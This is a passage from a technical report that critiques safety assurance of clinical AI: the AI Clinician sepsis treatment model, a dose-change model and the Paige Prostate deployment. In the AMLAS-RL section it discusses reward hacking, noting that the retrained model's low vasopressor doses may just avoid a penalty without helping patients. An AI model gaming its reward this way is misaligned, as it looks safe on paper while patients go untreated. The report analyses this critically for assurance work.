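MAP is mean arterial pressure and CVP is central venous pressure, both in mmHg. CVP is measured near the heart and gives a rough idea of how much fluid the circulation holds.

This is a practical way to derive a requirement from a hazard when nobody knows the right answer. A doctor can read scenario D, disagree with the figure of 10 litres and propose another. Paterson and colleagues report that scoping and requirements were a significant challenge because the disease and the hospital setting are so uncertain, and that clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work on them together.

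However, the scenarios do not limit how often the model may recommend an unsafe decision. Festor and colleagues compare the model with the doctors in the records, so the standard is in effect "safer than those doctors". An AMLAS ML safety requirement would need a numerical limit and a reason for choosing it.

### A penalty of 30 points

The original AI Clinician recommended significantly fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors made in scenarios A, B and D. In scenario C the difference was not statistically significant, but with only 661 decision points, the test could not have detected a difference of less than about five percentage points. The model tends to recommend less fluid than doctors give, which helps it in scenario D but not in scenario C.

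Festor and colleagues then changed the reward. Whenever a recorded decision matched one of the scenarios, they subtracted 30 points, and they retrained the model with these penalties included. They found the figure by trial and error, as the amount that was necessary and sufficient to change the policy. The results were:

| | Unsafe decisions | Share of all decision points | Reduction compared with clinicians | Estimated policy value (median) |
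|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% | – | 0 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% | 6.6% | 99.5 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.92% | 11.9% | 90 |

The published reductions are 6% and 12%. The clinicians' total is uncertain, because the counts for the four scenarios add up to 22,489, which is 1,000 more than the published total. Some decisions may have matched two scenarios, or there may be a misprint. If 22,489 were correct, the reductions would be 10.7% and 15.8%.

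Either way, the improvement is small. On the published figures, the retrained model makes 2.6 fewer unsafe recommendations per 1,000 decisions than the doctors. It still makes 18,929 unsafe recommendations, even though the University of York describes the scenarios as "unquestionably dangerous". One likely reason is that the policy gives a single recommendation for each state, and a state can contain patients on both sides of a threshold such as 55 mmHg.

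A penalty also discourages an unsafe decision without forbidding it. Total rewards in the original model range from −100 to +100, so survival is worth 200 points more than death. The model should therefore accept a 30-point penalty whenever the unsafe dose appears to raise the chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points. A team could defend such a trade-off, but it would have to do so on clinical grounds, and setting the penalty by trial and error would not be enough.

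An alternative to the penalty is a filter that checks each recommendation against the four scenarios before a doctor sees it. This would remove every recommendation that counts as unsafe under those scenarios, but someone would have to decide what to show instead. A team could use the penalty to make unsafe recommendations rarer and the filter to catch the rest.

The retrained model also recommended low doses of vasopressor more often. Festor and colleagues suggest that this may correct cases of untreated low blood pressure. But scenario A applies only if the patient receives no vasopressor, so even the smallest dose avoids the penalty, whether or not it is enough to raise the pressure. The count of unsafe decisions could therefore fall without any improvement in patients' treatment.

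All these counts come from the training data, not from separate verification data. They show that the penalty changed the policy, but they are weak evidence that the reduction would hold for new patients.

### Were the doctors' decisions unsafe?

Scenario A accounts for about 70% of the doctors' unsafe decisions. When a patient's pressure was below 55 mmHg, doctors gave little or no treatment more than half the time. Either care in these units was often dangerously poor, or the records omit something the doctors knew.

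Festor and colleagues provide some evidence for the second explanation. They trained separate models to predict, from a patient's measurements, when a doctor would make an unsafe decision. Unsafe decisions in scenario A were associated with milder organ failure, low lactate (a sign that tissues are getting enough oxygen) and no sedation. Doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

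Other unsafe decisions were probably deliberate too. After some kinds of bleeding around the brain, doctors use vasopressors to keep blood pressure abnormally high. Some patients were dying, and their doctors had stopped treating low pressure. Festor and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and that dying patients inflated the doctors' count of unsafe decisions and distorted what the model learned. They reply that they excluded patients whose treatment had been limited or withdrawn, as far as the records allowed, so the remaining cases should mainly reflect time pressure, scarce resources or other unrecorded factors. But those unrecorded factors can include good medical reasons. A panel of doctors could review a sample of the full records and estimate how many of the decisions were mistakes.

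The thresholds are also open to dispute. Festor and colleagues accept that there is no clear cut-off for low or high blood pressure and that CVP is a poor measure of fluid volume. They reply that expert clinicians refined the scenarios over several rounds, within the limits of the available data. They also repeated the comparison over a range of blood-pressure thresholds. The repetition is the stronger defence because it shows that the model's advantage in scenarios A, B and D did not depend on one exact pressure, but it does not support the other thresholds, such as the 10 litres in scenario D.

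Some hazards are missing, including rapid fluid infusions for patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. Festor and colleagues say later iterations can add more scenarios, and they describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient.

### What a policy value of 90 means

The policy value estimates the total reward that patients would earn if doctors followed a given policy. Nobody has followed the AI Clinician's policy, so its value has to come from patients treated under another one. A common method, importance sampling, gives each recorded patient a weight:

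w = ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

For each step t, π is the probability that the model would choose the recorded action and μ is the probability that doctors would. Patients count heavily if their doctors acted as the model recommends, and little or not at all otherwise. If the model's recommendations differ from normal practice over many steps, a few patients can determine the result.

Festor and colleagues take the values of 99.5 and 90 as evidence that the penalties did not significantly compromise performance. They also point out the main difficulty, that the value depends directly on the reward function. They expected the retrained model to score lower because they had added penalties, and note that it still scores far above the clinicians.

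But the drop of 9.5 points is hard to interpret. Each penalised decision deducts 30 points, so about one for every three patients would explain the whole drop. Some of the drop could instead reflect additional deaths. Scoring the retrained policy with the original reward would separate the two, but the study does not report that score.

The values are also implausible as estimates of survival. If survival scores 100 and death scores -100, a value of 0 means half the patients died. In the records used to build the original model, fewer than one in five died within 90 days. A value of 99.5 would mean almost everyone survived. Unless the team changed the scale, the gap between 0 and 99.5 reflects the estimation method more than the treatment.

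Other studies of sepsis treatment show that results depend heavily on such choices. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* compares policies trained with different reward functions. Estimated mortality under these policies ranged from 11.3% to 17.2%, against 14.5% for clinicians, so one reward function produced a policy that looked worse than ordinary care. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* found that the learned policy could also change significantly with the input features, the length of the time steps and even the random seed, an arbitrary number used to start training.

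Because of these same difficulties, Festor and colleagues did not compare the outcomes of patients who received safe decisions with those of patients who received unsafe ones. It is therefore still unknown whether avoiding the four scenarios would save lives.

### Repeated decisions about the same patients

The significance tests have a further weakness. The objection is this report's own. For each scenario, Festor and colleagues compare the proportions of unsafe decisions with a z-test:

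z = (p_AI − p_H) / √(p(1 − p) · 2/N)

Here p_AI and p_H are the proportions for the model and the human doctors, p is their average, and N is the number of decision points at which the patient met the condition. The formula treats the model's and the doctors' decisions at these points as 2N independent decisions.

But many of the decision points concern the same patient, just as many video frames show the same road sign. If the records cover the same 17,083 patients as the original model, each patient has an average of about 58 decision points. If the 29,089 decision points in scenario A came in runs of ten with a correlation of 0.5, the correction used for video frames would reduce the effective number to about 5,300. In that case, the test would make a difference look more certain than it is.

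The decisions are also paired, since the model and the doctor face the same patient at the same moment. If they often agree, pairing has the opposite effect, and the formula understates the certainty. The usual test for paired data uses only the disagreements. If b is the number of times the doctor alone was unsafe and c the number of times the model alone was, the statistic is (b − c)/√(b + c). This test still assumes that the pairs are independent. It would be better to resample whole patients at random, keeping all their decisions together, and measure how much the difference varies.

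The large differences may well remain significant under such a test, but the published p-values cannot establish this. In any case, p-values would not show that the scenarios identify real mistakes.

### Sudden changes of dose

An unsafe dose is easier to define relative to the previous dose. Vasopressors act within minutes, so a sudden large change can make blood pressure collapse or surge. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) studied this hazard in a different reinforcement-learning model, also trained on MIMIC-III.

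The safety analysis began with the clinical workflow. A doctor chooses a dose, then sees the model's recommendation and makes the final decision, and a nurse gives the drug. Recording the doctor's first choice makes it possible to measure how much the model influences the final decision. Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers then applied a set of guidewords to the workflow, such as "omission", "late" and "incorrect". They identified six hazards for vasopressors, including no drug, the wrong drug and a sudden change of dose.

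They listed 19 possible causes of the sudden change, from a kinked line to a doctor who accepts a bad recommendation. Five concerned the model's design, and each of these led to a requirement. One was that the model's inputs must contain enough information to control sudden changes. These requirements came under an overall one, that sudden changes in the recommended dose must be "close to clinician practice".

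Jia and colleagues then counted the patients with at least one change of more than 0.75 µg/kg/min between consecutive doses. Among 2,160 test patients, 60 (3%) had such a change in the doses their doctors gave, and 756 (35%) had one in the doses the original model recommended. An overall score for expected survival would not have shown this difference.

They made two changes. They added the relative change from the previous dose to the model's inputs, and they added a term to the loss function:

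λ max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

V is the difference between the recommended dose and the previous one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Changes of up to 0.75 carry no penalty, and above that the penalty grows with the size of the change. After retraining, the number of patients with a sudden change fell by 77.5%, to 170 (8%). These patients were not in the training data, so this result is better evidence than the counts for the AI Clinician.

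Jia and colleagues consider the requirement met, although 8% is nearly three times the doctors' rate and "close" has no numerical definition. The limit of 0.75 also misses some large jumps. The model chooses between five dose levels with typical values of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A jump from 0 to 0.786 counts as sudden, but a jump from 0.04 to 0.786 does not, because the change is 0.746. A model could therefore pass by recommending a very small dose, rather than none, before jumping to the highest level.

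The top claim of the safety case, which is drawn in GSN, is that the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors is controlled, but the case marks the branches for fluids and for the other vasopressor hazards as undeveloped. To support a claim about interpretability, Jia and colleagues trained a simpler model to show which measurements influence the recommendations. This model predicts only whether the patient should receive a vasopressor, not how much, so a doctor cannot use it to understand a sudden change of dose.

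### Adapting AMLAS to reinforcement learning

The AI Clinician study covered even less of the AMLAS process than its results table might suggest. Festor and colleagues state that they did not address data management, because the original 2018 publication had already described the data, and did not test the deployed model in the field, because they thought more work on retrospective records should come first.

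Delaying field tests is sensible when a mistake could kill a patient. The reason for omitting data management is less convincing, because describing the data does not show that they are sufficient for the new requirements. For example, a data requirement derived from Scenario C might have specified many more patients with both low blood pressure and low CVP, and the team would then have known before training that 661 decision points were too few.

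There is also a problem of fit, since York designed AMLAS for supervised learning. Paterson and colleagues name reinforcement learning as an area where the method needs further work. York researchers took this up in a version called AMLAS-RL, which Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, describe. They keep the six stages but change what some of them involve:

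- Requirements apply to sequences of actions, because a single action is often neither safe nor unsafe by itself. If the model controls the whole system, its requirements may be the same as the system's.
- Data management produces plans for training, internal testing and verification in place of three data sets. The developers do not see the verification plan.
- The development log must record the reward function, and testers must look for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted.
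- After deployment, the log of erroneous behaviour has to cover sequences of states as well as single errors.

Reward hacking is a useful way to think about the AI Clinician's low vasopressor doses. Under AMLAS-RL, a verification team would have reason to check whether those doses were adequate or merely avoided the penalty.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. In 1,000 internal tests it reached the goal 60.2% of the time, which passes the threshold by less than the margin of error of about three percentage points. It spent an average of 16 steps in unsafe zones, but some missions may have exceeded 20.

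The verification team then ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6%, and the time in unsafe zones rose to 23 steps. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle fails two of its three requirements in this situation and that the developers should return to the data management stage. The example shows how targeted tests can expose a weakness that random tests miss, but it does not end in a completed safety case.

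Testers can start a simulated vehicle near the obstacle as often as they like, but the AI Clinician's developers had only the records of patients admitted to Boston hospitals. AMLAS-RL still needs guidance for models that learn from fixed records, especially on how to judge recommended treatments that no doctor in the records gave.

### Doctors as a safeguard

The AI Clinician is meant to advise doctors, so its safety also depends on whether they reject bad advice. In 2022 the University of York described a planned test in a simulated intensive-care unit as work on the deployment stage of AMLAS. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues reported the results in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025).

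Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each assessed six simulated patients. Each simulation had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors prescribed both drugs, saw a recommendation, and could then revise their prescription. They also said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two unsafe. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports that doctors in a pilot agreed with 93% of these classifications.

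The researchers wrote all the recommendations, so the experiment tested how doctors react to such advice but did not test the AI Clinician. A deployment test in the AMLAS sense would also have to show that the real model works with the hospital's data and equipment.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They either stopped 92% of the unsafe recommendations or asked for a senior colleague's opinion on them. The claim in the study's abstract that 92% of clinicians "rejected" unsafe advice overstates the result, because that figure includes doctors who only asked for a second opinion. About 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead without a senior colleague's help.

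Explanations did not seem to protect the doctors from unsafe advice. When the advice was unsafe, they looked at the AI screen more often, but they did not look more often at the explanations on it, and they did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor to find out what was wrong. Two junior doctors changed their minds when the nurse tried to persuade them to accept unsafe advice.

Several features of the experiment probably made the doctors more alert than they would be on a ward. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, compared with about 2% from the retrained model in the retrospective study, and people tend to miss rare errors. The doctors were under no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet evaluated the tool prospectively. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation cannot reproduce the competing demands of a real unit, and that their extreme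 definition of unsafe doses may have made bad advice easier to spot. They defend the design as much more realistic than written case descriptions and free of risk to patients.

Combining the two studies in a safety case requires assuming that doctors recognise the model's actual errors as easily as the invented ones. On that assumption, doctors would stop 83% of the 1.9% of recommendations that are unsafe, and only about 0.3% of all recommendations would be unsafe and reach a patient. The assumption may fail in scenario A, where doctors in the records withheld treatment more than half the time. They would be unlikely to stop a recommendation to do what they were already doing, so human oversight may be weakest against the most common unsafe decision.

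Advice can also influence doctors who don't accept it. In the simulation, doctors changed their prescription in 46% of cases after seeing a recommendation. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examines such effects by sorting treatments into those the AI mentioned, those similar to them, and the rest. A safety case that counts only accepted and rejected recommendations would miss these effects.

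Evidence from patients treated with such advice remains scarce. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in sepsis care, concludes that most available evidence is still retrospective and suited to generating hypotheses. It describes decision support as appropriate at this stage but calls for stronger evidence before any system adjusts treatment without supervision.

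## Observation in live hospital use: AI-assisted prostate biopsy reporting

Paige Prostate is a commercial program that searches images of prostate tissue for cancer. Unlike the AI Clinician, it has already contributed to the diagnosis of real patients. In the Articulate Pro study, pathologists (doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples) at NHS hospitals in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol used it on 1,049 cases.

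In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) analysed what might go wrong at one of the hospitals and drafted a deployment safety case, which is a safety case for using an already approved product at a particular site. In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026) measured how the program performed at all three hospitals and how the pathologists' work changed. Compared with these measurements, several of the likelihoods that Jia and colleagues had estimated look too low.

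### What Paige shows the pathologist

To test for prostate cancer, a clinician takes several thin cores of tissue with a needle. The laboratory slices and stains the cores, mounts them on glass slides and scans the slides. Paige analyses each slide separately. Its detection module labels the slide suspicious or not suspicious. On a suspicious slide, it marks the single point most likely to contain cancer and provides a tissue map, an overlay that fades out the tissue it classifies as harmless. A grading module then grades the cancer and measures its extent.

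Pathologists grade prostate cancer with the Gleason system, which numbers patterns of growth from 1 to 5, although they almost never use 1 or 2. They add the most common pattern to the highest of the others, so a tumour that is mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4 scores 3 + 4 = 7. A newer scale condenses the scores into Grade Groups 1 to 5. Doctors may offer active surveillance to a man in a low group, monitoring the cancer to delay or avoid radical treatment. Grading is subjective, and pathologists often disagree.

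The labels for training the detection module came from pathology reports and recorded whether a slide contained cancer, but not where. Experts therefore didn't have to outline tumours by hand, but the model had no correct locations to learn from. Four of the eight hazards described below concern locations.

The US regulator, the FDA, has approved only the detection module, and only for a second read, in which pathologists reach their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. British and European approvals also allow a concurrent read, in which the AI's results are available throughout. Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, a summary of the FDA's record, reports that in a set of 728 slides the module flagged 94.5% of those with cancer and cleared 94.0% of the benign ones. But an earlier briefing by the British health-assessment body NICE, *Paige Prostate for prostate cancer*, listed no British studies,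 and the experts NICE consulted pointed to a lack of prospective data, meaning data collected from new patients as they come in.

### Does the safety case count as an application of AMLAS?

Paterson and colleagues describe the Paige safety case as a recent application of AMLAS and connect it with the scoping and deployment stages. Jia and colleagues mention AMLAS only under related work, as a method for evaluating a machine-learning component during development, and do not go through its stages or use its argument patterns. Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli of York co-wrote both papers, so the difference is probably in how strictly each paper uses the word "application".

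The stricter description fits better. The analysis covers matters that AMLAS assigns to deployment and shows why a team may have to revisit the hazards it first identified, but it does not test whether a developer can complete the method.

### Three hospitals, three integrations

Jia and colleagues first mapped the clinical workflow from the biopsy to the final report. Paige analyses the slides with the standard stain, and the pathologist can click an "AI button" to see its results. The pathologist then combines the findings from all the slides into one diagnosis for the patient.

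All three hospitals used this workflow, but each integrated Paige differently. One connected it directly to the laboratory information management system, the database that holds specimens and results. Another used its specimen tracking system. The third exported images daily and uploaded them to the cloud. Pathologists who have to move between separate programs are more likely to match a result with the wrong patient.

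The hospital in the safety case did not allow Paige direct access to patients' identities, so the hospital's database selects the relevant slides, removes the identifying details before sending them, and later matches the results to the patients. This protects privacy, but if the database matches a result to the wrong patient, a man with cancer could receive another man's clear result, however accurate the model is.

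The hospital's IT specialists developed a safeguard called contextual launch, in which the database generates a unique web address for each patient and the pathologist opens the results through it. A hospital without such specialists might not have found a solution so easily. Jia and colleagues report that one of the main difficulties of the deployment was getting access to other software suppliers and getting them to cooperate.

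### Eight hazards from five guidewords

A team of clinical, machine-learning and safety experts then applied guidewords to the workflow, as in the study of sudden dose changes in sepsis. Their method, SHARD, uses "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "incorrect". The team found no meaningful hazard for "early", and the other four produced eight hazards:

| Guideword | Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk |
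|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | H1: Paige clears a slide that contains cancer | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Commission | H2: Paige flags a benign slide | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Incorrect | H3: right to flag the slide, but the marked point is benign | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| Incorrect | H4: the tissue map omits part of the cancer | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Incorrect | H5: the tissue map includes benign tissue as well as the cancer | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
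| Incorrect | H6: the tissue map shows only benign tissue | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Incorrect | H7: Paige's Gleason score differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| Late | H8: Paige's output is delayed | Low | Negligible | Minor |

The team applied the same guidewords to the technical workflow to find causes. For example, a mismatch between slides and patients can lead to H1 or H2.

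Four of the hazards had already occurred in the hospital. On one slide, the marked point was benign (H3), while a cancer 0.6 millimetres across lay elsewhere. The tissue map showed the cancer but also some benign tissue (H5). On another slide, Paige gave a score of 4 + 4 = 8, but the pathologist saw mostly well-formed glands and reported 3 + 4 = 7 (H7). In a third case, Paige flagged a benign slide (H2), but the patient had cancer in a different specimen, so he would have been diagnosed with cancer anyway.

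### How the team rated the risks

The team combined probability and severity in a matrix:

| Probability | Negligible | Minor | Moderate | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: likely, often, frequent | Minor | Moderate | Major | Major |
| Medium: can happen, but not frequently | Minor | Moderate | Moderate | Major |
| Low: unlikely, rare, remote | Minor | Minor | Minor | Moderate |

Under the team's rules, a major risk is unacceptable and must be reduced. A moderate risk needs either further mitigation or a justification that the benefits outweigh it. None of the eight hazards was rated major, and Jia and colleagues conclude that no further controls are necessary.

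The ratings are inconsistent in how they account for the pathologist. The probabilities describe how often Paige makes an error, before any pathologist can notice it. Jia and colleagues defend this by arguing that clinicians are so good at preventing harm that the software's own behaviour is more informative. But some of the severity ratings depend on the pathologist coping. A delayed result is rated negligible because the pathologist can work without it. H1 and H2, however, are given the severity of a wrong diagnosis, which normally happens only if the pathologist makes the same mistake as Paige. It would be clearer to estimate separately how often Paige errs, how often the pathologist corrects the error and how much harm uncorrected errors cause.

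### A bow-tie diagram for a misplaced marker

Jia and colleagues illustrate H3 with a bow-tie diagram, which puts the hazard in the middle, its causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. Controls on the left make the hazard less likely, and controls on the right limit the damage.

The only cause shown for H3 is that the model misidentifies the suspicious area, which could lead the pathologist to overlook the cancer on that slide. Testing and validating the model should make this error rarer. If it still happens, the tissue map may show the right area. Training teaches pathologists not to rely on a single point, and the instructions leave the final decision to them.

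An earlier retrospective study gives evidence that the consequence is realistic. A pathologist correctly diagnosed cancer on a slide. Paige flagged the slide too but placed its marker on benign tissue, and the pathologist changed the diagnosis to benign. Paige had no tissue map at the time. Jia and colleagues rate the severity as negligible because pathologists using the current version have still found the cancer, but they would revise the rating if pathologists became less vigilant over time. The map is useful, but Paige's software also produces it, so an unusual piece of tissue might cause errors in both the map and the marker.

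### Five claims still waiting for evidence

The team drew the safety argument in GSN. The top claim is that sufficient controls are in place for the risks of deploying Paige in the hospital. Below it are claims about H1, H2, H3 to H7 as a group, and H8. These rest on five claims at the lowest level:

- Testing, training, instructions and extra stains control the model's false negatives.
- Similar measures control its false positives.
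- Contextual launch controls mismatches between slides and patients.
- Testing, training, instructions and the tissue map control errors in location and grading.
- Error messages, repeated requests and other software measures control failed or late processing.

All five carry the diamond that marks an undeveloped claim. Jia and colleagues expect the evidence to come from the wider evaluation and the hospital's clinical safety team. Until then, the diagram shows which controls exist but not whether they work. For example, evidence for contextual launch could come from a test in which staff send slides from many patients at once and check that every result returns to the right record.

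Grouping H3 to H7 also makes it harder to see that the tissue map may help with a misplaced marker but does little to correct a wrong Gleason score. A separate claim for grading would have made it clear that controlling this hazard depends almost entirely on the model's accuracy and the pathologist's judgement.

### What the deployment revealed

Jia and colleagues compared their hazards with the list from Paige's development. H4 to H7 are more precise versions of a general hazard on that list, false quantification or grading of cancer. The tissue map had reduced the risk from H3. The risks from H1 and H2 were unchanged because contextual launch offset the new danger from removing patients' identities.

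They conclude that the deployment created new hazards that nobody could have identified during development. This is too strong for H4 to H6, which come from the tissue map. The manufacturer added the map to the British and European version and could have analysed it before any hospital installed it. H7 arises from using the detection and grading modules together, which was also foreseeable. The possible mismatch of slides and patients, which the analysis lists as a cause rather than a hazard, is the best example of a danger that depends on the site. Paige's developers could not have predicted its details, which resulted from one hospital's privacy rule and database.

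### How the Articulate Pro study worked

The study included 1,613 cases over about two years from June 2022, at three hospitals that Browning and colleagues anonymise as sites A, B and C. In the first phase, pathologists reported 564 cases without AI. The second phase was a small pilot. In the third, pathologists completed a report without AI, locked it and then looked at Paige's results. If the two differed in certain ways, the pathologist had to order another test or ask a colleague before issuing the final report. In the last phase, a concurrent read of 604 cases, pathologists could consult Paige whenever they liked.

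The third phase is the most informative about safety because it preserves the pathologist's unaided opinion, but it was also the least practical. Site C stopped after 11 cases because the data entry and compulsory checks took too long, so the main results from this phase cover 386 cases at sites A and B.

In 21 of the 386 cases (5.4%), the final report differed from the locked one. Nineteen changes were to the Grade Group and two to the diagnosis. Panels of specialists judged that five changes (1.3%) could have affected the patient's care:

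- Two men moved from benign to a more serious category. One had a small Grade Group 1 cancer and went under active surveillance. The other had a suspicious area that was not conclusive, and his doctors continued to monitor him with blood tests.
- One man moved from Group 3 to Group 2, which added active surveillance to his options, but he chose treatment.
- Two men moved to a higher group, which made treatment more likely.

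With only five such cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3%. It is also uncertain how many of the 21 changes Paige caused. The final grade matched Paige's in only nine of the 19 regraded cases. In two, the grade moved in the opposite direction from Paige's suggestion, and in another Paige's grade had matched the original. Some of the changes may have happened simply because a second pathologist looked at a difficult case. A comparison group in which colleagues rechecked a similar number of cases without AI would have separated the two effects.

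Browning and colleagues estimate that using Paige throughout the UK could improve 3,000 to 5,000 reports a year. This estimate assumes every change was an improvement, but no expert panel established the correct diagnosis. The estimate could also be too low, because all the pathologists in the study were specialists and Paige might help general pathologists more.

### Grading disagreements were common

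The third phase also provides the clearest test of a hazard rating. For H7, the team had rated a grading disagreement as "medium", meaning that it can happen but not frequently. At site A, Paige and the unaided pathologist agreed on the Grade Group in 117 cancer cases, or 63%. (The paper gives the total as 183, which would make 63.9%, but its stated 63.2% fits the 185 graded cancers in its patient table.) At site B, they agreed in 50 of 98 cases, or 51%. They therefore disagreed in more than a third of cases at site A and almost half at site B.

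Some of these disagreements were between Groups 4 and 5, a distinction that rarely affects immediate treatment. Without them, the disagreement rates are still about 32% and 40%. The grades were more than one group apart in 7% of cases at site A and 13% at site B.

Browning and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Between Paige and the pathologists, it was 0.51 at site A and 0.38 at site B. Browning and colleagues consider this similar to agreement between pathologists, citing values of 0.4 to 0.5 for general pathologists and 0.6 to 0.7 for specialists. The study's own pathologists had a kappa of 0.63 with each other in a separate exercise. Paige therefore agreed with these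 specialists about as well as a general pathologist might, although the exercise used different cases and a different form of kappa.

Kappa is also a poor measure of harm. Jia and colleagues warn that confusing pattern 3 with pattern 4 may be more dangerous than confusing 4 with 5, and that a standard score can fail to reflect this difference.

If H7 were rated "high" in probability and kept its moderate severity, the matrix would make it a major risk, which the team's rules do not allow. The first of two possible defences of the original rating is that it refers to slides, whereas the study counted cases. If each patient had four cancerous slides and Paige disagreed about only one of them in 40% of patients, the rate per slide would be 10%. But the rate per case is more relevant to harm, because doctors plan treatment for a patient, and at the hospital in the safety case the highest score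 from any specimen becomes the score for the whole case.

The better defence is that a disagreement need not be an error by Paige or cause any harm. Sites A and B recorded 116 grading disagreements in total, and only three of the resulting changes might have affected treatment. This suggests that H7 is more frequent but less severe than the team thought. A high probability and a minor severity would still give a moderate risk. However, pathologists had to investigate most disagreements during this phase, so the results do not show how often a pathologist adopts a wrong grade from Paige during a concurrent read, which is the event that could hurt a patient.

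### False alarms and missed cancers

Counting errors per case rather than per slide has opposite effects on H1 and H2. In the FDA's test, Paige flagged 6% of benign slides. Cases in Articulate Pro had about eight slides each. If errors on different slides were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a benign case with eight slides would be 1 − 0.94⁸, or 39%. Paige missed 5.5% of cancerous slides, but it would clear a case with cancer on three slides only if it missed all three, which would happen about once in 6,000 such cases on the same assumption.

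The study's results for whole cases were as follows. A case counts as positive if the final diagnosis was cancer or atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), a suspicious area too small or unclear to be called cancer:

| | Second read, site A | Second read, site B | Concurrent read, site A | Concurrent read, site B | Concurrent read, site C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive cases that Paige flagged | 96.7% | 96.4% | 99.3% | 100% | 95.3% |
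| Benign cases that Paige cleared | 59.0% | 76.9% | 89.6% | 82.4% | 100% |
| Cleared cases that were benign (negative predictive value) | 76.7% | 83.3% | 96.8% | 100% | 86.7% |

False alarms affected 34% of benign cases in the second-read phase and 10% in the concurrent phase. These rates, and the 6% rate across slides, are too high for the description "unlikely, rare, remote" that Jia and colleagues gave to H2. Rating its probability as medium would make H2 a major risk in the matrix. In practice the pathologists rejected these alarms, so part of the problem is that the risk rating combines how often Paige errs with how severe a wrong diagnosis would be. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that false positives are more common than false negatives, because Paige's designers gave priority to finding cancer.

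The negative predictive values understate how well Paige ruled out cancer. Of the 174 cases that Paige cleared, 17 were positive, but 15 of those were ASAP, which Paige's developers had not trained it to recognise. The other two were cancers, both at site B. The pathologists said Paige was most useful for supporting a benign diagnosis. Relying on it in this way seems reasonable for ruling out cancer but not ASAP.

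### A reference diagnosis made with the AI's help

All the figures in the table compare Paige with the final report, which the pathologist wrote after seeing Paige's results or with access to them. The comparison is therefore partly circular, and Paige appears more accurate the more the pathologists rely on it. Suppose that 100 patients have cancer and Paige misses five. If the pathologists find all five, Paige's recorded sensitivity is 95%. If Paige's negative results lead them to overlook two of the five, the final reports include only 98 cancers, of which Paige found 95, so its recorded sensitivity rises to 97%. The two overlooked cancers count as correct negatives.

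The problem is greatest in the concurrent phase, when Paige's results were available from the start and no second check was compulsory. It is smaller in the second-read phase but remains, because the colleague who settled a disagreement could see both opinions, and usually nobody checked further when Paige and the pathologist agreed. The problem does not affect the figures for grading agreement, because they use the pathologist's locked report. Browning and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent reference diagnosis and explain that expert panels would have delayed patients' results.

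Circularity does not explain all the differences between the phases. At site A, the share of benign cases that Paige cleared rose from 59% (95% interval 42% to 74%) to 90% (80% to 96%). Browning and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to the small number of benign cases and describe the margins of error as "not so dissimilar", but these two intervals do not overlap. If pathologists had begun to accept Paige's false alarms, the share of positive diagnoses should have risen, but it fell from 84% to 80%. Differences between the patients, or in how carefully pathologists examined borderline tissue, may be more likely explanations.

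### Faster reports and fewer extra stains

Browning and colleagues found their largest effects on the laboratories' work. They compared the phase without AI with the concurrent read:

| Site | Mean time to report without AI | With AI | Adjusted change (95% interval) | Cases with extra stains without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 163.4 hours | 130.6 hours | −30.1 (−40.7 to −19.5) | 38.9% | 24.1% |
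| B | 134.4 hours | 140.1 hours | +6.4 (−7.8 to +20.6) | 25.7% | 14.0% |
| C | 302.7 hours | 274.3 hours | −28.9 (−61.1 to +3.4) | 40.0% | 20.7% |

Only site A had a statistically significant reduction in time. It had the most cases and could open Paige directly from its database. At site B, a second pathologist routinely rereads every case before a scheduled meeting, which probably determines the time taken with or without AI. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, other changes during the two years could have contributed. Staffing also changed at site C, where only two of the four pathologists in the last phase had taken part in the first.

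The fall in extra stains is more consistent. These stains, called immunohistochemistry, use antibodies to help show whether a doubtful area is cancer. After the hospitals introduced Paige, the share of cases with such a test fell by between 38% and 48%. This matters for the safety case because Jia and colleagues list the stains as a control for both H1 and H2, so introducing Paige reduced the use of one of the controls on its errors.

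Many of the missing tests may have been unnecessary. Browning and colleagues suggest that Paige made pathologists more certain, which would be a benefit if the certainty was justified. A hospital could check this by staining a random sample of the cases in which the pathologist saw no need for staining.

### The pathologist as a risk control

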